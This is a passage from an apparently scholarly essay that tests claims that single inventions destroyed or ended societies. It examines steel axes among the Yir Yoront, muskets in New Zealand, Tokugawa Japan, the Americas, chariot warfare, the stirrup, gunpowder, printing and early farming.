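The best-known claim that an imported tool was destroying a society concerns the Yir Yoront, hunter-gatherers on the western side of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. In *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (1952), the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp argued that steel hatchets from Christian missions were bringing down their whole culture. He had worked among the Yir Yoront and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935, when many of them still lived in the bush. John Taylor's thesis *Of acts and axes* (1984) sets out Sharp's argument step by step and tests his prediction.

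The stone came from quarries about 650 kilometres to the south. It passed through a chain of trading partners, who exchanged it for spears tipped with stingray barbs. Both goods gained value the further they moved from their source. The partners met at large ceremonies, which people attended partly to trade.

Older men controlled this trade, so they made and owned all the axes. Women, young men and children had to borrow axes from older male relatives, and kinship rules determined which relative to ask. Each loan was a small reminder of who had authority over whom. In religion, the axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, whose myths explained its origin and whose men alone could act out those myths.

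A few steel hatchets had probably arrived along the old trade routes, and others came from men who worked on cattle stations. The missionaries supplied far more. They sold hatchets in the mission store, handed them out at festivals and as wages, and gave them to anyone they thought deserving, including women and children. Older men distrusted the missionaries and often went without, so some now had to borrow hatchets from younger relatives, and sometimes from women.

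The steel hatchet kept its edge better than stone and was easier to fit with a new handle, and as a tool it caused no trouble. The trouble came from a change in who handed it out. The trading partnerships fell into disarray, and men had less reason to attend the ceremonies. People also had to deal with an unfamiliar kind of authority, a white "boss" who could give orders to a whole group regardless of age, sex or kinship.

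Sharp thought the worst damage would be to belief. The myths held that the world had been fixed at the beginning of time and that each kind of thing belonged to a clan. No myth established whether steel axes belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, which had the stone axe, or to the Ghost clan, which already had many European things. Sharp believed that all the other new goods would raise similar questions, until there were too many for the myth-makers to resolve. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system".

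Lauriston Sharp predicted that the Yir Yoront would abandon the totemic beliefs that tied each clan to its land and to particular animals, objects and events. He expected anxiety to follow, then perhaps more sorcery, or apathy, until missionaries helped them build a new view of the world. His 1937 doctoral thesis had gone further, warning that such a collapse could destroy a society even beyond the range of "European guns and poison". This is close to a pure version of the claim that a discovery can destroy a stable society, because the collapse he described did not require conquest.

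### What John Taylor found

Claims of this kind are rarely checked in the field, but Taylor checked Sharp's, starting in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that Anglicans had founded thirty years earlier. At first sight, the settlement's records supported Sharp. The clergy had baptised some 270 people by 1967, and almost half of the recognised marriages had taken place in church.

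The people gave a different impression. In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor reports that church attendance had fallen, but children and adults could name their main totems without hesitation. He mapped the sacred sites and could link his maps to Sharp's. In the bush, people behaved as if spirits and powers filled the country. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them.

The myth-makers had coped by changing the myths. One clan told of the different peoples of the world fleeing a fire in a great grass hut. In the version Taylor recorded, white people jumped out first and were not burnt. He suspects someone had added the passage about the races, since the story makes complete sense without it. People identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a creator who lived in the sky and sometimes climbed down a magical rope.

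The people of Edward River also invented rituals. By custom, a family abandoned the hut in which someone had died. This was easy when huts were made of palm thatch but impossible once the government had built permanent houses. They therefore developed a "house opening", with a feast and dances, after which another family could move in. Some of the dances came from the old initiation ceremonies, which they had last performed in 1946.

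Taylor traced Sharp's mistake to his list of more than 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, with few shared, there would have been over 5,000 totems, close to a catalogue of everything in the world. A belief system like that might well break when something appeared that was not in the catalogue. Taylor could not find any lists nearly as long. He came to see a totem as a label for an episode in a myth, and the myths as a clan's title to its land. On this view, nobody needed a myth for the steel hatchet. The people of Edward River assumed that Europeans had their own stories for European things, and when drink caused trouble they complained that they did not yet have the story for alcohol.

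The evidence that the beliefs survived is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why. Taylor never collected a list of totems from the clan Sharp had described, so he could not tell whether that clan was unusual or had since forgotten most of its totems. His test also has a gap, because most of the Yir Yoront still in the bush moved to another mission, Kowanyama, while Edward River was largely home to their neighbours. But Sharp had meant his prediction to apply to those neighbours as well, so the result still counts against it.

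Parts of Sharp's account hold up. Taylor does not dispute the old pattern of ownership and borrowing. He also accepts that European goods caused real anxiety in the 1930s, though he attributes it to uncertainty about how to secure a regular supply. The people solved that problem by asking for a mission of their own. Nearly all of them had left the bush by 1942, and the rites meant to increase wild food lapsed once a store provided most of their food.

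Authority among relatives lasted better than either Sharp or the government expected. After 1967, Queensland officials appointed Aboriginal foremen, councillors and police to prepare the settlement to run itself. According to Taylor, residents would take orders from white managers but refused to let one of their own exercise more power than kinship allowed. The plan stalled, with the white managers still in place.

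By the standard set out at the start, this was a transformation. The clans survived and kept their claims to land and much of their belief, but they lost their hunting economy and political independence. When Taylor returned in 1988, the settlement suffered from widespread alcohol abuse, rape, child neglect and fights that fairly often ended in killings. He does not try to explain these problems, and blaming them on the hatchet would be as speculative as Sharp's original forecast.

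### Missions, cattle stations and killings

The hatchets arrived in a region that Europeans had already entered by force. In 1864 the brothers Frank and Alick Jardine drove 250 cattle up the peninsula with a party of ten. Taylor cites an estimate that the party shot and killed at least 30 people in one clash near the Mitchell River. About the North's *Battle of Mitchell River* estimates 38 deaths for the expedition and notes that the real number may have been much higher.

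Cattle stations took up land around the lower Mitchell from the 1880s. People later said that stockmen sometimes kidnapped boys and girls from the reserve to work as station hands and servants. In testimony reproduced in So That We Remember's *october four*, Jerry Hudson recalled that cattlemen further north, on the Batavia River, had killed most of one people, with "only fifty left out of 300".

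The Yir Yoront escaped the worst of this partly because an 1897 act allowed Queensland to set aside a long stretch of coast as Aboriginal reserves, which limited the spread of the stations. Even so, Sharp found the population was falling at the same rate in the bush and on the missions. He did not think introduced diseases were responsible and suspected the pressures of contact instead.

The removal test that Fogel applied to railroads helps separate the effects of the hatchets from those of the missions. Without steel hatchets, the cattlemen would still have taken land to the south, and the missions would still have attracted people with flour, tobacco and cloth. Without the missions, hatchets would probably have come in slowly through the old trading partners, and the older men might have controlled them as they had controlled stone. The threat to the elders' authority therefore came mainly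 from how the missionaries distributed the hatchets, rather than from the discovery of steel, which was not recent.

The steel axe could matter much more to people who depended on clearing land. *The revolution of the ax* describes forest farmers who had to burn slowly through large trunks before they could cut them. A steel axe changed the whole pattern of their work. The Yir Yoront grew no crops, so they gained only a better version of a tool they already had.

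### Muskets in New Zealand

By the 1820s, Māori tribes needed muskets to be safe, whereas they could live without steel axes. European ships had begun bringing muskets to New Zealand early in the century, but the first ones made little difference. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui, the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took some muskets into battle against Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed them and won before Ngāpuhi could make good use of the guns.

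Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi chief who survived that defeat, concluded that he needed many more muskets. He visited England in 1820 and returned the next year by way of Sydney with several hundred. His war parties then attacked tribes across the north of the country, many of which had almost no muskets.

This started an arms race. A tribe that had been raided, or expected to be, needed muskets quickly, and traders wanted flax fibre and food in return. Preparing flax by hand was slow, so tribes with muskets had a reason to raid for captives to do it, and the captives' labour bought more muskets. People who fled the raids entered the territory of other tribes, who then had to arm as well. No chief could end the race by refusing to take part, since that would only make his people easier to attack. The race slowed in the 1830s, when most tribes had guns and attackers could no longer expect an easy victory.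 The spread of Christianity probably helped to slow it too.

Nobody counted the deaths at the time, but historians usually put them at around 20,000, and some estimates reach 40,000. The population when Europeans arrived is also uncertain. A common estimate is about 100,000, which would put the loss at between a fifth and two-fifths over roughly three decades. Both shares exceed Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation. Yet the tribes, their chiefs and their kinship system were still there in 1840, when many of those chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown.

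Historians disagree about whether the Musket Wars among Māori should be named after the weapon. Ron Crosby's *The Musket Wars* (1999) emphasises muskets and the upheaval they caused in tribal boundaries. Angela Ballara's *Taua* (2003) argues that Māori fought these wars for the same reasons as earlier ones, chiefly to settle old grievances and defend their group's standing, and that many of the campaigns would have happened without muskets.

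The potato further complicates Crosby's side of the argument. Europeans introduced it in the late eighteenth century. It yielded more than the kūmara, the sweet potato Māori already grew, and it did well in colder districts. Women and captives could raise a large surplus, which freed men to travel and fed war parties hundreds of kilometres from home. Māori could also sell potatoes for guns. James Belich, another historian of New Zealand, has suggested that "potato wars" would be as good a name for the Musket Wars.

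Crosby and Ballara partly answer different questions. Old grievances explain why a tribe attacked a particular enemy, but tribes had held grievances for centuries without fighting on this scale. Muskets and potatoes explain the scale better. In Mackie's terms, each was probably a necessary part of a larger set of conditions, which would mean the musket was not the single cause.

The worst outcome was on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had followed a law against killing for many generations. In 1835 some 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, whom the wars had already displaced, arrived on a European ship. They killed hundreds of Moriori and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 to roughly 100 by the early 1860s. Moriori descendants live on the islands today, but their independent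 order ended within a generation. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to meeting the full definition of destruction. The invaders depended on a foreign ship and foreign guns, but disease and the conditions of slavery also killed many people after the first attack, and the law against killing had left the Moriori with no practice in war.

### Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family won the last stage of that war and ruled from 1603 as shoguns, military governors who held power in the emperor's name. They restricted gunmaking to a few licensed centres.

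Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made this episode famous. He argued that Japan had deliberately gone back to the sword, partly because the samurai, its warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman. He took this as evidence that a society can choose to give up a technology. Specialists in Japanese history have been sceptical. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used to scare boar and deer from their crops. The shogun and the great lords also kept guns in their armouries. Demand fell mainly because the wars had stopped, which also left little pressure to improve the weapon.

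Perrin's critics are more convincing on this point. The Tokugawa won power with guns and then controlled who could make them, rather than giving them up, so guns supported the Tokugawa order for two and a half centuries.

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy anchored near the shogun's capital with four warships, two of them steamers. He demanded that Japan open its ports, and he returned the next year with a larger fleet for an answer. The shogunate had no navy that could resist him. It signed a treaty in 1854 and much broader commercial ones in 1858, against the emperor's wishes.

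The treaties did more damage to the shogun's government than the ships' guns. They made the shogun look weak, gave his opponents a reason to act against him in the emperor's name, and opened Japan to trade that drained its gold and raised prices. Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful domains in the south-west, bought modern weapons. Chōshū defeated the shogun's army in 1866, the last shogun gave up his powers in late 1867, and his enemies proclaimed a new government under the emperor in January 1868.

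The Tokugawa regime had lasted 250 years when Perry arrived. Laplace's rule, which uses only a regime's age, would have given it a 94 per cent chance (251/266) of surviving another fifteen. It fell within that time, but one such failure does not show that the estimate was wrong.

How much the steamships mattered depends on how weak the shogunate already was. It had run deficits for decades and debased its coinage. A famine in the 1830s killed great numbers of people, and in 1837 a former official, Ōshio Heihachirō, led a revolt in Osaka. Reforms in the early 1840s failed. But no domain had openly made war on the shogunate for two centuries, and it had survived severe famines before. If these troubles gave it a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it would have had an 86 per cent chance of lasting from 1853 to 1868 without any foreign threat. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have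 been only 46 per cent. Perry's arrival looks like a cause at the lower rate, but more like a trigger at the higher one. The lower rate seems more plausible because the shogunate had gone so long without armed challengers, though nobody can measure the actual risk.

Steam was also only part of the reason Japan yielded to Perry. Another American officer, James Biddle, had come with two sailing ships in 1846 and left without a treaty. Perry's steamers could move against the wind, which made his threat more credible, but he also had firmer instructions and a more aggressive manner than Biddle. Japanese officials knew that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War a decade earlier. They gave way to industrial power as a whole, of which the ships in the bay were only the visible part.

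Whether this was destruction depends on whether "society" means the political order or the people. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, and in 1876 it ended the samurai's hereditary stipends and their right to wear swords. The political order was destroyed, since the institutions that defined Tokugawa rule had disappeared for good within 23 years of Perry's arrival. The Japanese people were transformed, but most villagers kept their land and their language, and the emperor kept his throne and became far more prominent. Samurai did much of the dismantling themselves because they had decided that only a different kind of state could acquire the foreigners' technology and keep the foreigners out.

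### Conquest and disease in the Americas

The European conquest of the Americas is Bostrom's strongest case of destruction by imported inventions, and it seems at first to be a victory of steel weapons over stone ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, some horses and a small number of guns. By 1521, the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was in ruins.

Cortés won with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who fought beside him against an empire they hated. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and a large part of Tenochtitlan's population before the final siege. In the Andes, an epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac several years before Francisco Pizarro invaded. The Spaniards arrived as the war between Huayna Capac's sons was ending.

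Disease also caused most of the deaths afterwards. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) estimates that the Indigenous population fell by about 90 per cent, or some 55 million people, by 1600. There was certainly a catastrophe, but the number of deaths is much less certain because estimates of the original population vary enormously. Forced labour, famine and war made the epidemics deadlier, since people who are starving or have lost their homes are less likely to recover.

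The deadliest effect of ocean-going ships was to carry diseases across the Atlantic. The diseases were not themselves a discovery, but without the ships they would not have crossed when they did. Once the ships arrived, the spread of disease did not depend on any European skill or intention, so even visitors who came only to trade could have started an epidemic.

The history of West Africa makes it harder to attribute the fall of the Aztecs and Incas to ships, steel and gunpowder alone, because Europeans achieved much less there with the same technologies. Portuguese ships reached the region in the 1440s, and Europeans had guns there for centuries, but until the late nineteenth century they held little more than forts and trading posts along most of the coast. Malaria killed European newcomers in large numbers, while many Africans had some resistance to it. Old World diseases such as smallpox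 were already familiar in the region, and African states bought guns of their own.

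## Inventions said to have ended an old order

The fifth premise is that the discovery itself explains why the old order ended. One of the best ways to check this is to compare societies that faced the same technology but had different fates, as West Africa and Mexico did. Such comparisons can test four famous claims: that new infantry weapons brought down the Bronze Age palaces, that the stirrup produced feudalism, that gunpowder created the modern state, and that printing broke the Catholic Church's hold on Europe.

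### Infantry against chariots

In the thirteenth century BC, the eastern Mediterranean had rich, closely linked kingdoms, including Egypt, the Hittite empire in Anatolia and the palace states of Mycenaean Greece. According to the historian Robert Drews, almost every significant city or palace there fell within 40 or 50 years around 1200 BC, and many stayed empty. His book *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) attributes this to a military discovery.

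Drews thinks these kingdoms measured their strength in chariots, which served as moving platforms for archers. Foot soldiers mostly ran behind to finish off the wounded. The Hittite king could field 3,500 chariots at the battle of Kadesh. By one estimate, each chariot team needed eight to ten acres of good grain land, or roughly 30,000 acres for the whole force.

According to this account, people on the edges of the kingdoms realised shortly before 1200 that a swarm of infantry could defeat a chariot army. An archer in a moving chariot struggled to hit a running man, who could easily hit the chariot's horses with his javelin. The attackers also carried a type of long slashing sword from central and northern Europe. Their equipment was cheap, so a kingdom's wealth no longer protected it.

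Drews rejects the older theory that iron weapons were decisive. By his count, only 3 per cent of weapons from the twelfth century were iron, and iron did not overtake bronze until the tenth. He also doubts that drought was the cause, because records from the palace at Pylos show women and children receiving 128 per cent of the calories they needed shortly before it fell.

Egypt is the most useful comparison. In 1208 BC a Libyan king invaded it with allies from across the northern Mediterranean, the kind of force that Drews says chariots could not stop. The Egyptians killed some 10,000 of the invaders and captured 9,111 swords. Drews suggests that the failed invasion nevertheless publicised the new way of fighting. A reviewer of *The End of the Bronze Age* in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (1994) could not understand this claim, and such a heavy defeat does seem unlikely to have encouraged others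 to fight the same way. About thirty years after the Libyan invasion, Egypt also defeated the raiders whom historians call the Sea Peoples. It soon lost its possessions in the Levant, but its monarchy and temples survived.

The dates also weaken Drews's argument. Archaeologists have found the new swords in Greece and Cyprus in graves from before the palaces fell, so the kingdoms' own warriors seem to have had them too. The wave of destruction may also have been smaller than Drews believed. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies at the End of the Bronze Age* (2023), Jesse Millek re-examined 153 reported destructions and concluded that about three-fifths were misdated, poorly supported or imaginary. At Hattusa, the Hittite capital, the court appears to have left with its valuables before the buildings burned.

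Eric Cline's *1177 B.C.* (2014) is now the best-known alternative. Cline argues that drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and revolt struck kingdoms that depended on one another for grain, copper and tin, so each failure made the next more likely. Much of the evidence for drought appeared only after Drews wrote. Tree-ring data from central Anatolia, published in 2023, show an exceptionally severe drought in about 1198 to 1196 BC. Letters found at Ugarit, a trading city on the Syrian coast, contain pleas for grain.

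A weakness of Cline's explanation is that a list of every known misfortune is hard to refute. But it explains why kingdoms with different enemies failed at about the same time, and why raiders might have been on the move. Few specialists now accept Drews's theory as a complete explanation. Better infantry probably helped the raiders sack cities, but it doesn't explain why so many states couldn't rebuild.

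### The stirrup

Feudalism, in the traditional sense, was a system in which lords granted land to mounted warriors in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. In 1887, the German scholar Heinrich Brunner proposed that it grew out of a new kind of cavalry warfare (summarized in Gans 2002). In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup had made this warfare possible and so led to feudalism.

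White argues that stirrups brace a rider, so he can strike with a lance using the full force of a galloping horse. In his account, Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks until his death in 741, recognised this advantage in the 730s and built up his cavalry. Warhorses, armour and years of training were too expensive for ordinary farmers, so Martel gave his fighters land to pay for them. Over the next two generations, Martel's successors spread the arrangement across much of Europe. A society in which free men both farmed and fought gave way to one ruled by mounted specialists.

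The first serious reply came a year later in *Technical Determinism*, a review by Peter Sawyer and R. H. Hilton. Sawyer, who wrote the part on the stirrup, objected that it made new methods of fighting possible but not inevitable. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach went through White's evidence point by point. He found little sign that Martel had given out land to create a cavalry, or that cavalry had dominated his armies. Stirrups were also rare, appearing in only 13 of some 700 male burials from eighth-century Germany. Burial customs make this count imperfect, but it is hard to reconcile with a sudden military revolution. According to Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, nobody had defended White by 1992.

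Armoured cavalry fought successfully without stirrups for centuries. Sloan (1994), in *The Stirrup Controversy*, cites the Goths and the heavily armoured horsemen of the late Roman world. One ancient novel describes a rider whose lance hung from straps around the horse, so the horse took much of the impact. Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle with four projecting horns, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tested it on her own horse. Hemming reports that their work showed a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups.

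Other societies had stirrups and armoured cavalry but no feudalism. The Byzantine army seems to have taken stirrups from the Avars, a steppe people, in the late sixth century, but it remained a professional force paid by the emperor. In Khurasan, in and around what is now north-eastern Iran, a Muslim governor made his troops adopt iron stirrups at the end of the seventh century. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but still fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066.

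White's answer to this second group was that a new device opens a door but does not force anyone to go through it, so he could accept that Byzantium and the Anglo-Saxons had used the stirrup differently. But his explanation then depends on why the Franks used it as they did. The reason would have to come from Frankish politics and landholding, which makes the stirrup only one part of the explanation.

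The social order may even have shaped the choice of weapons, rather than the reverse. Sloan describes an older theory that Frankish leaders already relied on small bands of strong men, who naturally chose the weapons best suited to fighting as individuals. Other historians also explained feudalism without the stirrup, as a response to Viking and Magyar raids that struck too quickly for a distant king to help.

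White's argument still circulates outside specialist circles, and Hemming quotes a 2021 university textbook that repeats most of it. Walton (2019), in *Determined disjunction*, credits White's book with helping to create the study of medieval technology. The current view is that stirrups made riders more effective, particularly in long fights, but were not necessary for a cavalry charge and did not produce feudalism. Many medievalists now also doubt that feudalism was ever a single system. If they are right, there may be no single event for an invention to explain.

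### Gunpowder and the cost of war

The case for gunpowder is stronger than the case for the stirrup, because nobody disputes that gunpowder changed warfare, though historians disagree about how much it changed government. Michael Roberts began the modern debate in a 1955 lecture, in which he proposed that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660. Commanders had begun arranging musketeers in thin lines that fired in turn, which required constant drill. Rulers therefore kept permanent armies and built larger bureaucracies to collect the taxes that funded those armies. A lord with a castle and a few hundred followers could no longer compete with such rulers.

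Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) shifted attention from muskets to fortresses. After French cannon overran Italian strongholds in 1494, engineers developed low, thick walls with angled bastions, which absorbed shot and let defenders fire along every face. A besieger had to surround a town with these walls for months, which took far more men. Parker estimated that Spain's armies grew from about 20,000 men in the 1470s to 300,000 in the 1630s.

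The new fortresses could ruin a small state. Siena, an Italian republic that had governed itself for centuries, began an ambitious set of fortifications in 1553. They were still unfinished when an imperial and Florentine army attacked the next year, and the republic had no money left to hire a relieving force. It surrendered in 1555 and soon passed to Florence. Siena never regained its independence, so this is a case of a political order destroyed in a gunpowder war. But it was a small republic facing an emperor and a richer neighbour, and such republics had lost wars long before cannon.

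In 1993, Clifford Rogers argued that Roberts and Parker had both begun their accounts too late. He described a series of revolutions separated by pauses. In the fourteenth century, infantry armed with pikes and longbows began to defeat armoured knights, which weakened the knights' position before guns mattered much on the battlefield. Cannon could reliably destroy walls only in the fifteenth century, when founders made longer barrels and powder became better and cheaper. Less than a century later, on this chronology, the bastioned fortress restored much of the defender's advantage.

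The state also began to grow before guns could fully explain it. Charles VII of France created permanent cavalry companies in 1445, four years before the campaign in which his artillery took the Norman castles, and he already had a regular direct tax to support them. Guns gave kings another reason to raise taxes, and tax revenue let them buy more guns, so it is difficult to say which came first. The nobility also survived. Many nobles became officers in the royal armies, and in France they kept most of their legal privileges until 1789.

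Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) extends Needham's comparison with China in much more military detail. Chinese armies used gunpowder weapons heavily and successfully. A rule of 1380 required a tenth of the new Ming dynasty's soldiers to be gunners, when European armies had relatively few. Andrade finds that Europe moved ahead in the late fifteenth century, but that Chinese forces caught up during the sixteenth and matched European ones in the seventeenth. In his account, a wide gap opened only in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

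He attributes these shifts largely to how often each region was at war. States that fought constantly kept improving their guns, while China's long peace after the mid-eighteenth century left its armies out of date. Chinese city walls also played a part. They had cores of packed earth and were often more than ten metres thick, so early cannon could do little damage to them. Gun-makers therefore had less reason to build large cannon than in Europe, where castle walls were tall and comparatively thin.

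The comparison cannot show that Europe would have changed in the same way without gunpowder, because Europe also had many rival rulers of similar strength, which China usually lacked. Most historians now accept that guns made war more expensive and helped large states absorb small ones, but they think this happened over three centuries or more rather than in a single revolution.

### Printing and the Reformation

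Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz in about 1450. By 1500, European presses had produced about eight million books, according to the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, or about 20 million, according to *What is an Incunabulum?*. The price of a book had by then fallen by around two-thirds.

Eisenstein argued in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing*, and later in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), that historians had badly underrated the shift from handwritten to printed books. Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text. Printers could issue hundreds of matching copies and correct errors in the next edition, and having so many copies made a text less likely to be lost. Scholars in different cities could compare the same page, and a protest that would once have stayed local could spread across a continent. Eisenstein believed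 printing played a large part in both the Protestant Reformation and the rise of modern science.

Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less reliable than this suggests. Printers made mistakes, changed texts and pirated one another's work. Johns notes that a pirated edition of Martin Luther's German Bible appeared before the authorised one. Readers came to trust print only after printers, guilds and scholars had spent generations developing rules about who could print what. This objection is serious for the argument about accurate texts but weaker against the argument about the Reformation, because a pirated pamphlet spreads a protest just as effectively as an authorised one.

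*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at about the same rate before printing, but from 1500 to 1600 the cities with presses grew at least 20 percentage points more. Dittmar attributes the difference to printed manuals, which taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping, and to printers' shops, which brought scholars and craftsmen together.

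Printers may have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway, so Dittmar used cities' distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing. Gutenberg's associates carried the secret recipe for casting type outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press. Suppose 40 per cent of nearby cities and 20 per cent of distant ones had presses, and the nearby group grew 10 percentage points more. If distance affected growth only through printing, the 20-point difference in presses produced the 10-point difference in growth, so a press would add 50 percentage points to a city's growth.

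The method's weakness is that being near Mainz may have helped cities grow for other reasons. If those reasons accounted for 5 of the 10 points in this example, the estimated effect of a press would drop from 50 to 25. Dittmar therefore repeated the test with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no clear effect for any of them. Using distance from Mainz, he estimated that a press added 78 percentage points of growth, almost four times the simpler estimate. The two estimates imply that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in that century.

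Most of the benefit of an early press went to ports. Among inland cities, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. A merchant's manual was presumably worth more in a place with cheap transport and foreign trade. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth*, a later study of more than 7,000 printing firms, examined how competition and the content of books shaped the effects of the press. When the owner of a firm died early, new printers tended to enter the city, and competition there increased for years. Even within Europe, the effect of the press depended on local conditions, and faster growth does not in any case end a social order.

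The Reformation is closer to a real ending. Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517, and by 1520 his works had sold over 300,000 copies. The usual pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was cheap and easy to hide, and a literate neighbour could read it aloud. Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. The raw figures suggest the opposite, because many printing cities were in countries that stayed Catholic. Rubin then allowed for differences such as size, location and the presence of a bishop, and finally used distance from Mainz in the same way as Dittmar:

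| Protestant by | Extra chance with a press, allowing for known differences | Extra chance, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 percentage points | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 11.0 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points |

Rubin thinks the first set of estimates is too low because the Church was one of the printers' best early customers. Presses went to places where it was strong, and those places resisted reform. This is plausible, but it means the larger figures depend heavily on the assumption about Mainz. The published version, Rubin (2014), emphasises only the figure for 1600 and describes 29 percentage points as a minimum. The effect shrank over the century as princes, armies and a Catholic revival became the main influences.

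The study can compare only places where cities differed in religion, which mostly means the Holy Roman Empire, the loose collection of states centred on Germany. It therefore leaves out Italy, which stayed Catholic although 56 of its cities had presses by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany. England had presses in only three cities and became Protestant through decisions made at court. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, warn against assuming that the German pattern applied elsewhere.

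Other conditions in Germany also helped Luther. Many of its cities largely governed themselves, and 50 of the 65 that answered directly to the emperor accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Some princes and councils wanted the Church's property. The emperor also needed their support against the Ottoman Turks, which made him more willing to compromise.

An earlier revolt against the Church had succeeded without printing. After the Church burned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus in 1415, his followers defeated several crusades and won recognition for their own form of worship in 1436. But their movement remained mostly in Bohemia, while Luther's spread across Germany within a few years. Printing may therefore have affected how far and how fast a revolt spread more than whether it could succeed.

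The Reformation also changed printing, and some of the increase in print that seems to explain Luther's success was a result of that success. Early presses had produced more copies than they could sell, according to *Print and the Reformation* (2017), so printers had good reason to welcome a popular author. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found that religious printing in German rose sharply just after 1517, in both Catholic and Protestant cities.

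East Asia had been printing for much longer than Europe without a comparable religious break. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the eighth century, Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Koreans printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377. Because Chinese has thousands of characters, movable type saved Chinese printers less labour than it saved Europeans, and a carved block could be stored until someone wanted more copies. The Chinese government printed the Confucian classics, and cheaper books helped more men study for the examinations that selected its officials, so printing there probably strengthened the existing order. The comparison is imperfect because the techniques and markets differed, but it shows that cheap books do not by themselves undermine an established authority.

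Of the four inventions, printing has the best evidence that it helped end an old institution quickly. Zürich and Nuremberg both abolished the Catholic Mass in 1525, ending a centuries-old religious system in those cities within a decade of Luther's protest. Their councils, guilds and populations carried on, so the cities were transformed, not destroyed. The press had been in use for 67 years before Luther used it to challenge the Church.

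### The conditions left out

All four claims begin with a real effect. Javelins could stop chariot horses, stirrups steadied riders, cannon broke castle walls and presses spread pamphlets. The claims are exaggerated when they leave out the conditions each effect depended on, such as kingdoms already short of grain, rulers with land to give away, high thin walls, or cities free to choose their own preachers. Those conditions are easy to overlook because they developed slowly and nobody invented them.

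The comparisons with Egypt, Byzantium, China and Italy show that the inventions were not sufficient, but an invention can still be a necessary part of a larger set of causes, in Mackie's sense. Printing was probably a necessary part of what made the Reformation spread so fast, and cannon may have been a necessary part of what brought down states like Siena. The case for the stirrup is the weakest, since cavalry could charge without it.

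## Farming and industry: the two largest changes

Farming and industry changed human life far more than the stirrup, the cannon or the printing press did. They are the strongest candidates for a civilisation-level discontinuity, an abrupt, large and lasting break in several measures of a whole society. Both were plainly large and lasting, but it is less clear that either was abrupt or destructive, or that a single discovery caused it.

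### The origins of farming

People in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds independently domesticated plants and animals and settled in farming villages, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, so farming had no single discoverer. These groups took up farming after the climate stabilised at the end of the last Ice Age, which may explain why they made the same change without contact with one another.

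The change to farming was also slow. People in the Near East gathered wild cereals for thousands of years before they sowed any. After sowing began, domesticated cereals, whose ripe grain stays attached until harvest, probably took a thousand years or more to replace the wild forms. Farming then spread from Anatolia across Europe at an average of about a kilometre a year and reached Britain in about 4000 BCE.

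What happened to the foragers varied from place to place. In Denmark they seem to have disappeared quickly. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft and colleagues, 2024) found that farmers replaced the local hunter-gatherers about 5,900 years ago, with little mixing between them. Genomes cannot show whether violence, disease or greater numbers caused this. *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe* (Bollongino and colleagues, 2013) describes people of forager descent, whose remains were found in a cave in western Germany, who still lived largely on fish some two thousand years after farmers had reached the region. Many of the Yir Yoront were still hunting and gathering in the 1930s.

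The Danish foragers' society may well have been destroyed within a generation or so. But farming was already thousands of years old by then, and it came with a population of farmers who brought their animals and perhaps their diseases. This is closer to the conquest of the Americas than to a society being destroyed by its own discovery.

### What made societies large

Farming is often credited with the later rise of states, cities and armies. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested this idea against the main alternative explanations. Their data came from Seshat, the databank that also supplied some of the evidence on how states age, and covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Within each part of the world, they chose regions where complex societies had appeared early, late and in between.

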